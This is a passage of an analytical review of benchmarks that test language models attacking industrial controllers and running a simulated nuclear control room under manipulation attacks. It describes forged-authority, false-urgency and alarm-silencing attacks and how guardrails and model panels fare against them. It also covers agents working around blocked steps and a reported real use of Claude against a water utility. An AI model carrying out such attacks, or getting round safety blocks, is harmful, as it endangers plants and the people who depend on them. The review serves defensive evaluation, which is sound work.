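| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 33.3% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

Keppler and colleagues' conclusion that models read files and traffic well but struggle to change a live system holds when the models lack the special tools. With the tools, GPT-5.1 did slightly better on the live tasks (98.1%) than on the configuration files (94.7%). GPT-5.1 is several versions behind OpenAI's current models.

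The special tools also changed how the models ranked as attackers. GPT-5.1 led the live tasks with or without them, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano fell from second and third with ordinary commands to fourth and fifth with the special tools. The rank correlation between the two sets of live scores is only 0.2. If a model's attack score barely predicts its attack score on the same tasks with better tools, I don't expect it to predict much about the model's skill at defence.

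CritBench also allows a rough comparison between attack and something closer to defence. Some of its traffic tasks, such as spotting an irregular setting in a stream of messages, are jobs a substation's defenders would do. The rank correlation between the traffic and live scores is 0.97 with the special tools and −0.1 with ordinary commands. Five models are too few to trust either number, and most of the traffic tasks test reading more than defending. Still, running only one of the two versions could have led to a confident and possibly wrong answer.

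The simulated device is not connected to a power grid, so when an agent opens a breaker, only a recorded value changes. Keppler and colleagues add that their tasks mostly cover the terminology and features of one family of standards, not the full range of an attacker's or defender's work.

### Rebuilding an attack on a water plant

In the third case, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used an attacking model to help defenders. It wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which a security team recreates a known attack to see whether its defences would stop it. Defenders usually learn of an attack from a written report, and someone then has to rebuild the attack step by step. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) estimates that this takes several weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars.

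PNNL built a harness called ALOHA that uses Claude to turn a plain description of an attack into a working copy of that attack. The team tried it on a model water treatment plant that the laboratory runs for the US government's cybersecurity agency. PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* points out that real plants are hard to test because they are "always on", which is partly why such model plants exist.

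According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the exercise used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025, the same model that played both sides in the 23 Battlegrounds matches. Claude took three hours to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps. When one of the team's prepared tools failed, it switched to another known technique and continued.

The "weeks" figure is PNNL's estimate, since no human team was timed rebuilding the same attack. The published accounts show that Claude could do the job, but they give no success rate and no comparison with other models. PNNL's release says that "defending" against the attack took three hours, while Anthropic says that reconstructing it took that long. Anthropic's version is more likely, because PNNL describes testing and strengthening the defences as later steps.

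### What an attack score is good for

Scores like these help to estimate a real threat. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes a report by Dragos, an industrial security company, on an attempt to take over a local water utility in Mexico. An unknown group used Claude, which identified the industrial systems and began to work out ways of reaching them without having been given any background on such systems. PLCBench starts with an agent that has already reached a controller, so it gives some idea of what might happen if such an attempt got that far.

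Attack tests can also show defenders what to fix. In PLCBench, the controllers' protective logic reacted mostly to extreme readings, so an attacker could still reach some harmful states and combinations of readings. Zhou and colleagues suggest four defences, though they tested none of them: guarding against those states too, restricting who can connect to a controller, checking each change against what the process is doing, and keeping access to detailed readings separate from permission to change settings. They recommend the last because the detailed readings had made the agents more successful.

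PNNL's method includes such a test. The defenders change something, ALOHA runs the attack again, and the defenders check whether it still works, much as in *RvB*. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, the team said it next wants to use ALOHA to check whether software patches remove a flaw.

### What an operator does that these attackers did not

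The attack tasks require some of the same skills as the work of an operator or adviser, so a buyer might hope that a model that can manipulate a plant can also help run it.

| Task | Skills an operator or adviser also needs | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PLCBench | Reading a controller; predicting how a process will respond | Keeping the process safe and running; calling a person when something is wrong |
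| CritBench, files and traffic | Understanding a substation's layout; noticing unauthorised changes | Deciding what to do about them and whom to tell |
| CritBench, live device | Using industrial protocols; checking a device's state | Weighing the effect on the grid; getting approval first |
| Water-plant exercise | Following a long procedure; recovering when a step fails | Noticing that a procedure is forged or unsafe |

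Understanding the process is probably the skill most likely to carry over from attacking to defending. An agent that can hold four linked tanks in an awkward state must have learned something about how they affect one another, and an operator needs the same knowledge to return them to normal. Zhou and colleagues also told their agents to make small changes and check the response, which is a good habit in a control room. One could test this connection by starting the same processes in a disturbed state and scoring how well each model restores them.

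But some traits that help an attacker would be dangerous in an operator. Anthropic praises Claude's "resourcefulness" in getting around a failed tool. In a control room, an action may fail because a safety system has blocked it, and an operator that worked around the block could cause an accident. PLCBench rewards an agent for trying again until something works, but an operator that gets an unexpected response may need to stop and ask someone.

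None of the three cases tests resistance to manipulation either. The agent gets its instructions from the researchers and scores well by following them. Nobody sends it a forged message from the plant manager, so even a perfect score would not show whether it could recognise one.

We also can't compare these attack scores with the same models' scores as operators. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as operators of a simulated nuclear control room: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B. None of them is among the eleven models in the three cases here, which are the five in each table and Claude Sonnet 4. The closest match is Qwen3.5, but the version in CritBench is about eleven times larger than the one in NRT-Bench.

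### Defence tests on similar equipment

Researchers have tested defences on similar equipment, though rarely in a way that ranks language models. The closest counterpart to PLCBench is *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), which uses data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for research, whose first stage inspired PLCBench's single tank. The paper tests a detector that combines a simulation of the plant with a language model. It detected all four attacks with either GPT-4.1-mini or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, while a conventional detector found only one.

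That is a good result for the combined system, but both models got the maximum score, and the simulation may account for most of the system's success.

Other tests involve no language model. *SRLR* (2025) covers methods for detecting attacks on PLCs, and Moore compares five purpose-built detectors on GOOSE traffic. All five did worse on data from a different source, so a detector moved from one substation to another may also do worse.

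*CyberCertBench* (2026) tests language models, but on exam questions. Every model scored lower on the specialised industrial questions than on the general ones, so a high score on a general security exam may overstate a model's knowledge of industrial plants.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested Claude agents in a role closer to an operator's job. The agents handled requests on a simulated power grid and sometimes approved unsafe ones after reading a planted note or faulty records.

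Facilities for testing models in both roles already exist. PNNL (2025) describes an exercise for human defenders on a scale-model seaport, part of the same set of platforms as the water plant. The cranes suddenly stop, containers move in unexpected ways, and the trainees have to work out why from the screens a real port would have. Researchers could have several models each defend the seaport in one session and attack it in another, then compare their attack and defence scores.

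## Models as operators of a simulated nuclear control room: NRT-Bench

In NRT-Bench, language models run a simulated nuclear power plant while another model tries to trick them into a dangerous mistake. Lee and colleagues, from the South Korean company AIM Intelligence and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), released it in June 2026. It is closer to the job a buyer would give a model in a control room than the attack tests on industrial equipment are. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated all the attacks and four other models ran the plant, so the study has no attack scores to compare with the operators' defence scores and cannot show whether attack skill predicts defence skill.

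It does show how well four models resisted manipulation in this job, and how much the answer changed with the method of testing.

### The crew, the plant and the attacker

The crew has five members. A senior reactor operator is in command, a reactor operator and a turbine operator each run one side of the plant, and an auxiliary operator does minor jobs in the field. A safety adviser reviews the others' decisions. The same model fills all five roles, so each result comes from a model working with copies of itself.

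The plant is a text simulation. Fourteen numbers, such as coolant pressure and reactor power, describe its condition, and fixed rules update them at each step. The simulator then classifies each of six critical safety functions as intact, degraded or lost. The idea comes from emergency guidelines for real reactors, which let operators check whether the basic protections are working before they know what has broken.

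| Critical safety function | What it means |
|---|---|
| Reactivity control | The chain reaction stays under control |
| Core heat removal | Water keeps carrying heat away from the fuel |
| Heat sink | That heat has somewhere to go |
| Coolant system integrity | The reactor's cooling water stays in its pipes |
| Containment integrity | The structure around the reactor stays sealed |
| Radioactivity control | Radioactive material stays inside the plant |

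A run ends as soon as the plant loses one of these functions, and the attack counts as a success. Degrading a function is not enough. The simulator's state determines whether the attack succeeded, so a judge model can't distort the ASR by misreading a conversation.

The attacker can act only by sending messages, through four channels. These represent an outsider such as a regulator, someone posing as a manager or maintenance worker, a compromised supplier, and a compromised AI assistant that the crew consults. A session lasts up to ten messages. After each one, the attacker sees whether a safeguard blocked it and whether it disturbed a safety function, along with a short excerpt of the crew's reaction. It can then adapt its next message.

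Fixed rules sort every action into one of seven authority classes, based on the type of action, the system it affects and the plant's state (normal, abnormal or emergency). Reading an instrument is in the lowest class. A major adjustment to a safety system is in class L3 in normal operation and L4 in an emergency, and the rules always forbid bypassing a safety system. The crew can't choose the class, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading them to call a dangerous action routine. The more serious actions need approval from a simulated human, which is another set of fixed rules.

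Researchers can switch on up to ten guardrails, one of which switches on the other nine. Some check whether the sender may order that class of action, whether a second operator has agreed, whether a message carries a valid signature, and whether the crew has cited a procedure. One requires extra disclosure when a request claims to be urgent, and another gives the safety adviser a separate channel for vetoes. The rest limit how many messages a sender can send and stop anyone from rewriting procedures or silencing the most important alarms.

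### Live attacks and recorded ones

In the first experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash attacked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, adapting to each model's responses. Half of the sessions began with the plant running normally and half with a small coolant leak. The researchers also varied whether the guardrails were on and whether the crew had an adviser. Each model went through 574 sessions. GPT lost a safety function in 23.7% of them (95% interval 20.4–27.3%) and Claude in 37.5% (33.7–41.4%).

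In the second experiment, a fixed-attack replay, Lee and colleagues sent 149 recorded sequences of attack messages, unchanged, to four models. The table shows the ASR for each type of attack. A lower ASR means the model defended better.

| Model | Posing as an authority (31 sessions) | Gradual escalation (41) | False urgency (48) | Extracting hidden information (29) | All (149) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
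| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.1% | 12.2% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% | 4.9% | 8.3% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6.5% | 12.2% | 16.7% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.9% | 7.3% | 16.7% | 10.3% | 12.1% |

Claude did clearly worse than GPT against live attacks but slightly better in replay, where it lost 13 sessions to GPT's 17. Chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time, so the replay doesn't show that Claude is the better defender. But we still need to explain why its large disadvantage disappeared.

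The recordings probably suited GPT's weaknesses better than Claude's. Lee and colleagues say that some of the recorded attacks were originally aimed at a "seed defender". They don't name it, but according to the appendix, no attack came close to succeeding in one of the eight test conditions. That fits GPT, which lost 1.4% of its sessions in that condition, but not Claude, which lost 43.1%. If GPT was the original target, the replay tested Claude with messages tailored to a different model.

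The results for one kind of attack fit this explanation well. When the attacker posed as the plant manager and demanded a serious action, Claude lost 50% of the live sessions but only one of the 19 replayed ones. GPT's loss rate hardly changed, at 24.2% live and 26.3% in replay.

With gradual escalation, however, both models resisted attacks much better in replay. Claude's ASR fell from 50.3% to 12.2% and GPT's from 29.2% to 4.9%. An attacker who builds trust over several messages has to respond to what the crew says, and a recorded attack can't do that even if the crew runs on the model it was written for.

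The selection of recordings must also have lowered the rates. Lee and colleagues kept only sessions with at least three attack messages, although they report that almost all losses happen within the first three. This excluded live attacks that succeeded with their first or second message, which include many of the most effective ones. The replay also left out the condition in which GPT had its largest lead over Claude, because no recordings from it passed the filters. Removing that condition from the live results narrows the gap between the models from 14 points to 10.

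A replay shows how several models respond to the same words, so it is useful for comparing their failures one by one. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would do against a live attacker who keeps changing the approach. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes defences that stopped most of a fixed set of attacks but let through up to 50% of attacks adapted to those defences. The adapted attacks ran only on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so some of that difference comes from the choice of cases.

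A buyer should give NRT-Bench's live results more weight, because a real attacker would adapt too. But those results come from a single attacking model, DeepSeek, whose style of persuasion may work better on Claude than on GPT.

### Does each model have its own weakness?

In the replay table, each model appears to have different strengths and weaknesses. GPT was the worst at resisting false authority and the best at resisting gradual escalation. Qwen was the best against false authority but tied for worst against false urgency. Lee and colleagues conclude that a single score hides what a buyer most needs to know.

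This is sensible advice, and the password and forged-authority results in Security Arena support it. But the profiles are uncertain. GPT's 22.6% is seven sessions out of 31, and its 4.9% is two out of 41. If all four models had the same profile, a table at least this uneven would still occur roughly a quarter of the time. GPT's apparent strength against gradual escalation is also absent from the live results, where gradual escalation was the second most effective type of attack against it.

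The differences are larger within narrower categories, which contain even fewer sessions. In 18 of the replayed sessions, the attacker tried to get the crew to silence alarms on the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure. Gemma lost seven of these sessions, Qwen four, Claude two and GPT one. Lee and colleagues had listed this attack under "universally robust defences" because GPT and Claude each lost less than 15% of the live sessions. The results for Gemma and Qwen show that two models were too few to justify "universally".

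### Safeguards that help one model more than another

Lee and colleagues also report that the same safeguards can protect one model and harm another. The next table gives the live ASR in all eight conditions, nearly all of which had 72 sessions per model.

| Plant | Adviser | GPT, no guardrails | GPT, all guardrails | Claude, no guardrails | Claude, all guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
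| Normal | Yes | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | No | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| Coolant leak | Yes | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On average, the guardrails lowered GPT's ASR from 27.1% to 20.2% and raised Claude's from 36.4% to 38.5%. The guardrails didn't measurably help Claude, but its increase is well within what chance would produce, so it isn't good evidence that they harmed it.

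The contrast is sharpest when the plant is running normally and the crew has an adviser. In that condition, the guardrails cut GPT's ASR from 18.1% to 1.4%, while Claude's rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. Lee and colleagues caution that this is a single condition run with one random seed, and that repeated seeds are needed to confirm the size of the effect. They also say the resulting 30-fold gap between the models arose under identical attacks, but DeepSeek generated the attacks on each model separately.

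They conclude that the direction of the guardrails' effect depends on the model and not on the conditions. Their own figures contradict this. The guardrails raised GPT's ASR during a coolant leak with no adviser, from 23.6% to 29.2%, and lowered Claude's in normal running with no adviser, from 38.2% to 33.3%. (The text of the paper credits the guardrails with an 11.1-point reduction for GPT in the first of these conditions, but the table places that reduction in the leak condition with an adviser.)

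The adviser's effect is even less consistent. With the guardrails on and the plant running normally, adding an adviser cut GPT's ASR from 20.8% to 1.4% and raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%. Lee and colleagues consider this the more consequential finding. But in the other three comparisons, the adviser lowered Claude's ASR by 5 to 11 points, and it raised GPT's by 17 points when there was a leak and the guardrails were off. Averaged over all four comparisons, the adviser lowered each model's ASR by about 3 points, so the claim that it helps GPT and hurts Claude comes from one pair of conditions.

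That pair may still reflect something real. According to the session logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT adviser vetoed. In the mode tested, the adviser could report concerns but not veto on its own, so the vetoes presumably went through the guardrail that gives the adviser a separate channel. That would explain why the adviser and the guardrails worked so well together for GPT in normal running, but not why the same combination still let 29.2% of attacks succeed during a leak.

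The adviser was also always a copy of the model it advised, so it seems likely to be misled by the same false story. Swapping the advisers between the GPT and Claude crews would show how much of the difference comes from the adviser and how much from the operators.

To explain the guardrail results, Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude gave more of its harmful instructions in ordinary prose, which the guardrails don't inspect, rather than as formal action requests. They give no counts to support this. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with their description of the simulator, in which every action that changes the plant passes through the classifier.

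Even so, a guardrail that checks whether the crew has cited a procedure can work only if the model cites procedures in the expected form. A guardrail's effect on one model is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another. The results of adding instructions in Security Arena also suggested this.

### Are the failures really disjoint?

Lee and colleagues claim that the four models' failures are "nearly disjoint", meaning that an attack that defeats one model hardly ever defeats another. Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. They see this as a reason to combine different models.

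These numbers sound remarkable until one works out what unrelated failures would look like. The models lost 17, 13, 18 and 17 of the 149 sessions (GPT, Claude, Gemma and Qwen). They therefore survived 132, 136, 131 and 132. If each model's failures were independent of the others', the chance that a session defeats at least one of them would be

1 − (132/149 × 136/149 × 131/149 × 132/149) = 1 − 0.630 = 0.370.

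Multiplying by 149 gives about 55 sessions. The chance that a session defeats all four would be

17/149 × 13/149 × 18/149 × 17/149 = 0.00014,

which gives about 0.02 sessions. So the zero that Lee and colleagues emphasise is what anyone should have expected from models that each fail about one time in nine, whether or not their weaknesses differ.

The same comparison works for the whole distribution. The paper reports that 37 sessions defeated exactly one model. The models had 65 failures in total, which leaves 28 for the 13 sessions that defeated more than one. Since no session defeated all four models, 11 must have defeated two and 2 must have defeated three.

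| Models defeated by a session | Sessions expected if failures are independent | Sessions observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 99 |
| One | 46.0 | 37 |
| Two | 8.4 | 11 |
| Three | 0.7 | 2 |
| Four | 0.02 | 0 |

The study found that 50 different sessions defeated at least one model. There would have been 65 if no session had defeated more than one model, and 18 if every attack that beat a stronger model had also beaten the weaker ones. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be 55. The failures therefore look close to independent, with slightly more overlap than expected, not less.

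The extra overlap may be real. If each pair of models that failed on the same session counts as one shared failure, there were 17, compared with about 10.6 expected by chance. A total of 17 or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Gemma and Qwen account for most of the excess. Each shared nine of its failures with at least one other model, compared with about five expected. Both were vulnerable to false urgency and to silencing the pressuriser alarms.

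The models may fail nearly independently because they have different weaknesses, as Lee and colleagues believe, or because an attack's success depends largely on luck, so that the same attack on the same model works on one run and fails on another. If every attack had the same small chance of success on every run, the failures of four copies of a single model would also appear independent and just as "disjoint".

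Luck certainly plays some part, as it did in the Security Arena replays. Five agents exchange messages in each session, so a small difference in one reply can change the rest of the session.

This kind of noise also makes shared weaknesses harder to detect. The average correlation between two models' failures in the NRT-Bench replay is about 0.07. By Spearman's formula, if failures in two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.37 between different models would be measured as about 0.07.

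Replaying the same 149 attacks several times against each model would show whether four different models are any better than four runs of one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) made this kind of comparison on a different task, in which 15 models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Using a different model therefore added more new information than asking the same one again, but much less than it would have if the models' errors were independent. NRT-Bench has a figure only for different models, so it can't make this comparison.

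### What this means for a panel of models

Lee and colleagues propose a panel in which several models review each action and any one of them can block it. Since no session defeated all four models, they calculate that such a panel would have had an ASR of 0% on these attacks. They call this an upper bound on what a panel could achieve and list practical problems, including costs, delays and an attacker who adapts.

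A panel of models can be useful even if their failures overlap. If the four models failed independently at the observed rates, an attack would defeat all of them about once in 7,300 sessions. But that estimate depends on the failures staying independent, and seeing no such defeat in 149 sessions is also compatible with a true rate as high as one in 50.

On other tasks they have not been independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the logical relationship between pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes for k judges:

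effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.2 votes. The four NRT-Bench models, whose correlation is about 0.07, would count as 3.3 votes, or 1.8 if their correlation rose to Kohli's level.

Choosing models from different developers should help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and between more accurate models. A panel of leading models may therefore be less diverse than one made up of the small models in NRT-Bench.

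Members of a real panel would also see the same instruments. If an intruder falsifies a pressure reading, four different models may all approve an action that would be safe if the reading were true. Xia measured this problem on a simulated power grid. When an automated safety check relied on the same evidence as the agent making the request, hidden false data led it to approve 95% of unsafe requests. A check that also used independent meter readings approved 3.1%. Xia also cites earlier experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A control room may therefore benefit more from a second set of sensors than from a second model.

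The replay did not test a panel's decisions either. Each session followed one model's crew from start to finish, and by the third message two crews might have been dealing with quite different situations. Even if Claude's crew survived a session that GPT's crew lost, Claude might not have blocked the action that GPT took.

A veto rule also lets an attacker block a necessary action by persuading just one panel member to refuse. During a coolant leak, for example, the crew has to authorise safety injection, which pumps water back into the reactor. If persuading a model to refuse were as easy as the attacks in the replay, it would work on at least one of the four models in about a third of sessions. The panel would then be very hard to trick into a dangerous action, but an attacker could fairly easily stop it from acting, which can also be dangerous in an emergency. A plant would need to decide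 beforehand which actions one member may block and which go straight to a person when the panel disagrees.

### What the simulator leaves out

The simulated plant is far simpler than a real one, and Lee and colleagues say that their results don't support conclusions about reactor physics. Each alarm depends on a single reading, for example, and a set of rules stands in for the human who approves serious actions, so no one can become suspicious and call the plant manager. The researchers built four scenarios but tested only normal operation and a small coolant leak, leaving out a loss of power and a ruptured steam-generator tube.

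Some simulators for language models are more demanding. In slides from KAERI, 차 (Cha) describes agents that look up written procedures and send commands directly to a reactor simulator, such as withdrawing a bank of control rods by five steps. Repeating the attacks on such a system would show whether the models' mistakes still matter when a command has to produce a realistic physical effect.

A more serious problem is that the study reports no results from sessions without an attack. The leak scenario damages the coolant system by itself, and the crew has to respond correctly to save the plant. Some crews might have failed with nobody trying to mislead them, and the study would count those failures as successful attacks. GPT's average ASR in the live experiment was 31% during a leak and 17% in normal running. An emergency may make GPT easier to manipulate, or GPT may not be good at handling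 leaks. *SiLR* (2026), a study of agents that manage simulated electricity systems, includes such a control. It ran 15 attack-free episodes alongside 60 attacks and found no failures in either group.

NRT-Bench doesn't score useful work either. In normal running, the plant stays within its limits unless someone acts on an attacker's message, so a crew that ignored every message would get a perfect score. A real crew has to act on genuine notices from regulators, suppliers and managers, and the test doesn't measure how often a model wrongly rejects them. Claude's higher ASR in the live sessions could partly reflect a greater willingness to follow instructions, which would be useful when the instructions were genuine.

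All four operators are small or inexpensive models, although Lee and colleagues describe them as frontier models. Their overall replay scores lie within 3.4 points of one another, so even if each had also taken a turn as the attacker, the results would have provided little evidence about whether attack and defence skill are correlated. Testing a wider range of models in both roles would be fairly easy with the simulator, since only the attacking model would need to change.

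Other researchers may have to wait for the dataset before they can try this. The paper's abstract says that the simulator, attacks and replay tools are released, but its appendix says that the dataset "will be" opened. When Lee and colleagues listed the paper on Hugging Face in July 2026, its page had no linked dataset. The planned records include each attack's outcome against its original target. Comparing those outcomes with a replay on the same model would give a first estimate of how much of the result was due to chance.

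## What to test before a model enters a control room

The language models now entering real control rooms do much less than the crews in NRT-Bench. They search documents, sort alarms and check requests, and a person decides what to do. A buyer should choose tests based on the job the model will have.

### How control rooms use language models in late 2026

In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it is open to commercial plants that belong to the industry groups that helped develop it. The article describes one part that uses regulations, standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and another that draws on records of operating experience. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant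 Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to bring AI into their operations this year and that most did.

NIVA's makers present it as a help to staff. Atomic Canyon's founder says in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that such tools should never replace workers. When the Electric Power Research Institute, one of the partners, showed the pilot version to the US nuclear regulator in March, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) labelled every screenshot "unverified output".

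California's grid operator, CAISO, uses a model to check requests to take power stations and lines out of service. The pilot dates from July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Khuhro, who works for OATI, the company that sells the tool, says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it is now in daily use. Every night it checks more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flags anything odd, and human reviewers make the final decision. CAISO's Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan also describe its suggestions as advisory in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Khuhro reports how fast the tool is but not how many problems it misses.

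Laboratories are developing similar advisers. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a tool that analyses grid alarms with a model running on the operator's own computers. *eGridGPT* is an early proposal for a model that tests actions in a simulation before suggesting them to grid operators. In a tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, physics-based software finds faults in a nuclear plant and a language model only explains them to the staff, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*.

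Some research systems go further and carry out actions on a simulated grid. Rafy (2026) lists four of these in *TwinGridShield* and found that three had no explicit check on what an action would do to the grid. One of the three is GridMind, which Argonne National Laboratory describes as a "co-pilot" for operators.

### Four jobs

A plant could give a model any of these jobs:

| Job | What the model does | What to measure |
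|---|---|---|
| Operator | Changes the plant's settings itself | Whether the plant stays safe and keeps running, with and without an attacker |
| Adviser | Answers questions and recommends actions | Wrong advice, missed problems, advice based on forged documents |
| Security analyst | Looks for intruders and responds to them | Intrusions found, false alarms, services interrupted |
| Hired attacker | Attacks a copy of the plant to find its weaknesses | Share of attacks that reach a harmful state |

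A model's attack score is direct evidence only of how well it would do as the hired attacker. It is some evidence of how well it would do as the analyst, since Kassianik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between scores for hacking and scores for investigating logs. There is no comparable evidence for the operator or the adviser.

NIVA and CAISO's tool are both advisers, so advising is the job most buyers need to test now. Advice is awkward to test because bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, whereas an operator's mistake shows up in the state of the plant. A test should therefore score the advice itself and record whether people act on it.

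Existing tests for advisers mostly measure knowledge. In *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, Behr (2025) reports that leading models did poorly when EPRI gave them questions that grid engineers should be able to answer, with GPT-5 scoring highest. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the scores are out of date. Even current scores on such a quiz wouldn't show whether a model would rely on a forged procedure.

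### Every model in every job

Researchers would need to test the same models in all four jobs in one simulated plant to find out whether attack skill predicts anything useful in a control room.

*A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) describes a simulated solar power network that would suit such a test. It has three teams: a red team attacks, a blue team watches the network, and a "green team" plays the engineers who run the solar plant. In the main scenario, the attacker guesses a home's Wi-Fi password, shuts down its solar panels, and then causes a power shortage at a military base. The green team sees the output drop and receives deceptive messages. The platform is for human trainees, and its developers leave the evaluation of the teams to later work, but models could fill the same roles. The simulators that train nuclear operators would be another option. Halldale's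 *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that two companies are already adding AI to them.

Each model should attack in two ways, by breaking into the plant's network and by sending messages meant to mislead the crew. These need separate scores because the break-ins test the security analyst's active defence, while the messages test whether the operator and adviser resist manipulation. Every attacker should face every defender except itself, to avoid the distortion that self-play caused in Security Arena.

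Most sessions should be live, with some replays of recorded attacks. To avoid the problems in NRT-Bench, researchers should randomly pick equal numbers of recorded attacks on each model and keep the ones that succeeded with the first message. They should replay each recording several times against every model, including its original target.

The harness needs the same care in every job, and researchers should report refusals separately from failures.

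The test also needs plenty of ordinary work, which NRT-Bench left out. Some shifts should have no attacker and no fault, and others should have a fault but no attacker. Some should include genuine urgent messages that the crew ought to obey. A defence that keeps intruders out by stopping the plant should lose points, as it would in a contest that scores availability.

False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is forged, and a model catches 95% of forged messages but wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it will flag 95 forgeries and 1,998 genuine messages. Fewer than one alarm in twenty will be real, and staff might soon stop reading the alarms.

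Needless shutdowns are rarer, so they take longer to measure. If a model runs 300 ordinary shifts without one, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. (This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of shifts without a needless shutdown.) At three shifts a day, a 1% rate would mean about 11 needless shutdowns a year. Ruling out more than one a year with the same confidence would take almost 3,300 shifts without one.

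Finally, the researchers should choose the types of attack beforehand and report the results for each type separately. An average would have hidden Opus 4.6's trouble with passwords in Security Arena.

### How many sessions

Telling two good defenders apart takes a lot of sessions. In the NRT-Bench replay the best and worst models lost 8.7% and 12.1% of their sessions. If those were their true rates, how many sessions would each model need for a test to detect the difference? The usual formula is

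n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0794 + 0.1064) / 0.001156 ≈ 1,260 sessions per model.

With 149 sessions per model, as in the replay, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 16%. Bigger differences are much cheaper to find:

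| Failure rates to tell apart | Sessions per model |
|---|---|
| 8.7% and 12.1% | 1,260 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 30% | 60 |

These numbers assume independent sessions. Running the same attack ten times gives less information than running ten different attacks once each. Replaying the same attacks against both models can help, because neither model then faces easier attacks by chance. But the correlation between models' failures in NRT-Bench was only about 0.07, so replaying attacks would reduce the 1,260 only to about 1,170.

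Comparing many models at once requires more sessions. Eight models make 28 pairs, and at the 5% level one or two of those pairs would look different by chance even if all eight models were equally good. A simple correction for this roughly doubles the sessions needed, to about 2,530 per model. Reporting results by attack type leaves fewer sessions for each comparison. If 1,260 sessions cover four types equally, each type has 315, enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of about 18%.

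### How many models

A buyer choosing between two models needs to run many sessions of each, but finding out whether attack skill predicts defence skill requires many models, because each model provides only one data point.

With eight models, a test would have 80% power only if the true correlation were about 0.85 or higher. Reaching the same power takes 14 models if the true correlation is 0.7, and 29 if it is 0.5. These figures assume scores without noise. Eight is therefore a bare minimum, and a study that found no significant link among eight models would be only weak evidence that no link exists.

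Given a fixed budget, it is better to test more models with fewer sessions each. Here are two designs for the contest between message-writing attackers and operators, leaving out each model's sessions against itself:

| | 8 models | 24 models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings | 56 | 552 |
| Sessions per pairing | 180 | 8 |
| Sessions per model in each role | 1,260 | 184 |
| Total sessions | 10,080 | 4,416 |

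The larger group needs less than half as many sessions, though each model's score is somewhat noisier. At a failure rate of 10%, 184 sessions give a standard error of 2.2 points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability is 25/(25 + 4.9), or 0.84. If the attack scores are equally reliable, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.59. Detecting that takes about 21 models, so the 24-model design could do it, unlike the eight-model one.

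The researchers should also record each model's score on a general exam, to see whether attack scores add anything. The partial correlation measures the link that remains between attack (a) and defence (d) after allowing for general ability (g):

r(ad, given g) = (r_ad − r_ag × r_dg) / √[(1 − r_ag²)(1 − r_dg²)].

Panfilov and colleagues report correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 between exam scores and the two skills. If attack and defence correlated with each other at 0.8, their partial correlation, controlling for exam scores, would be about zero. Attack scores would then add nothing to exam scores in predicting defence.

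### Is a separate test for each job worth the money?

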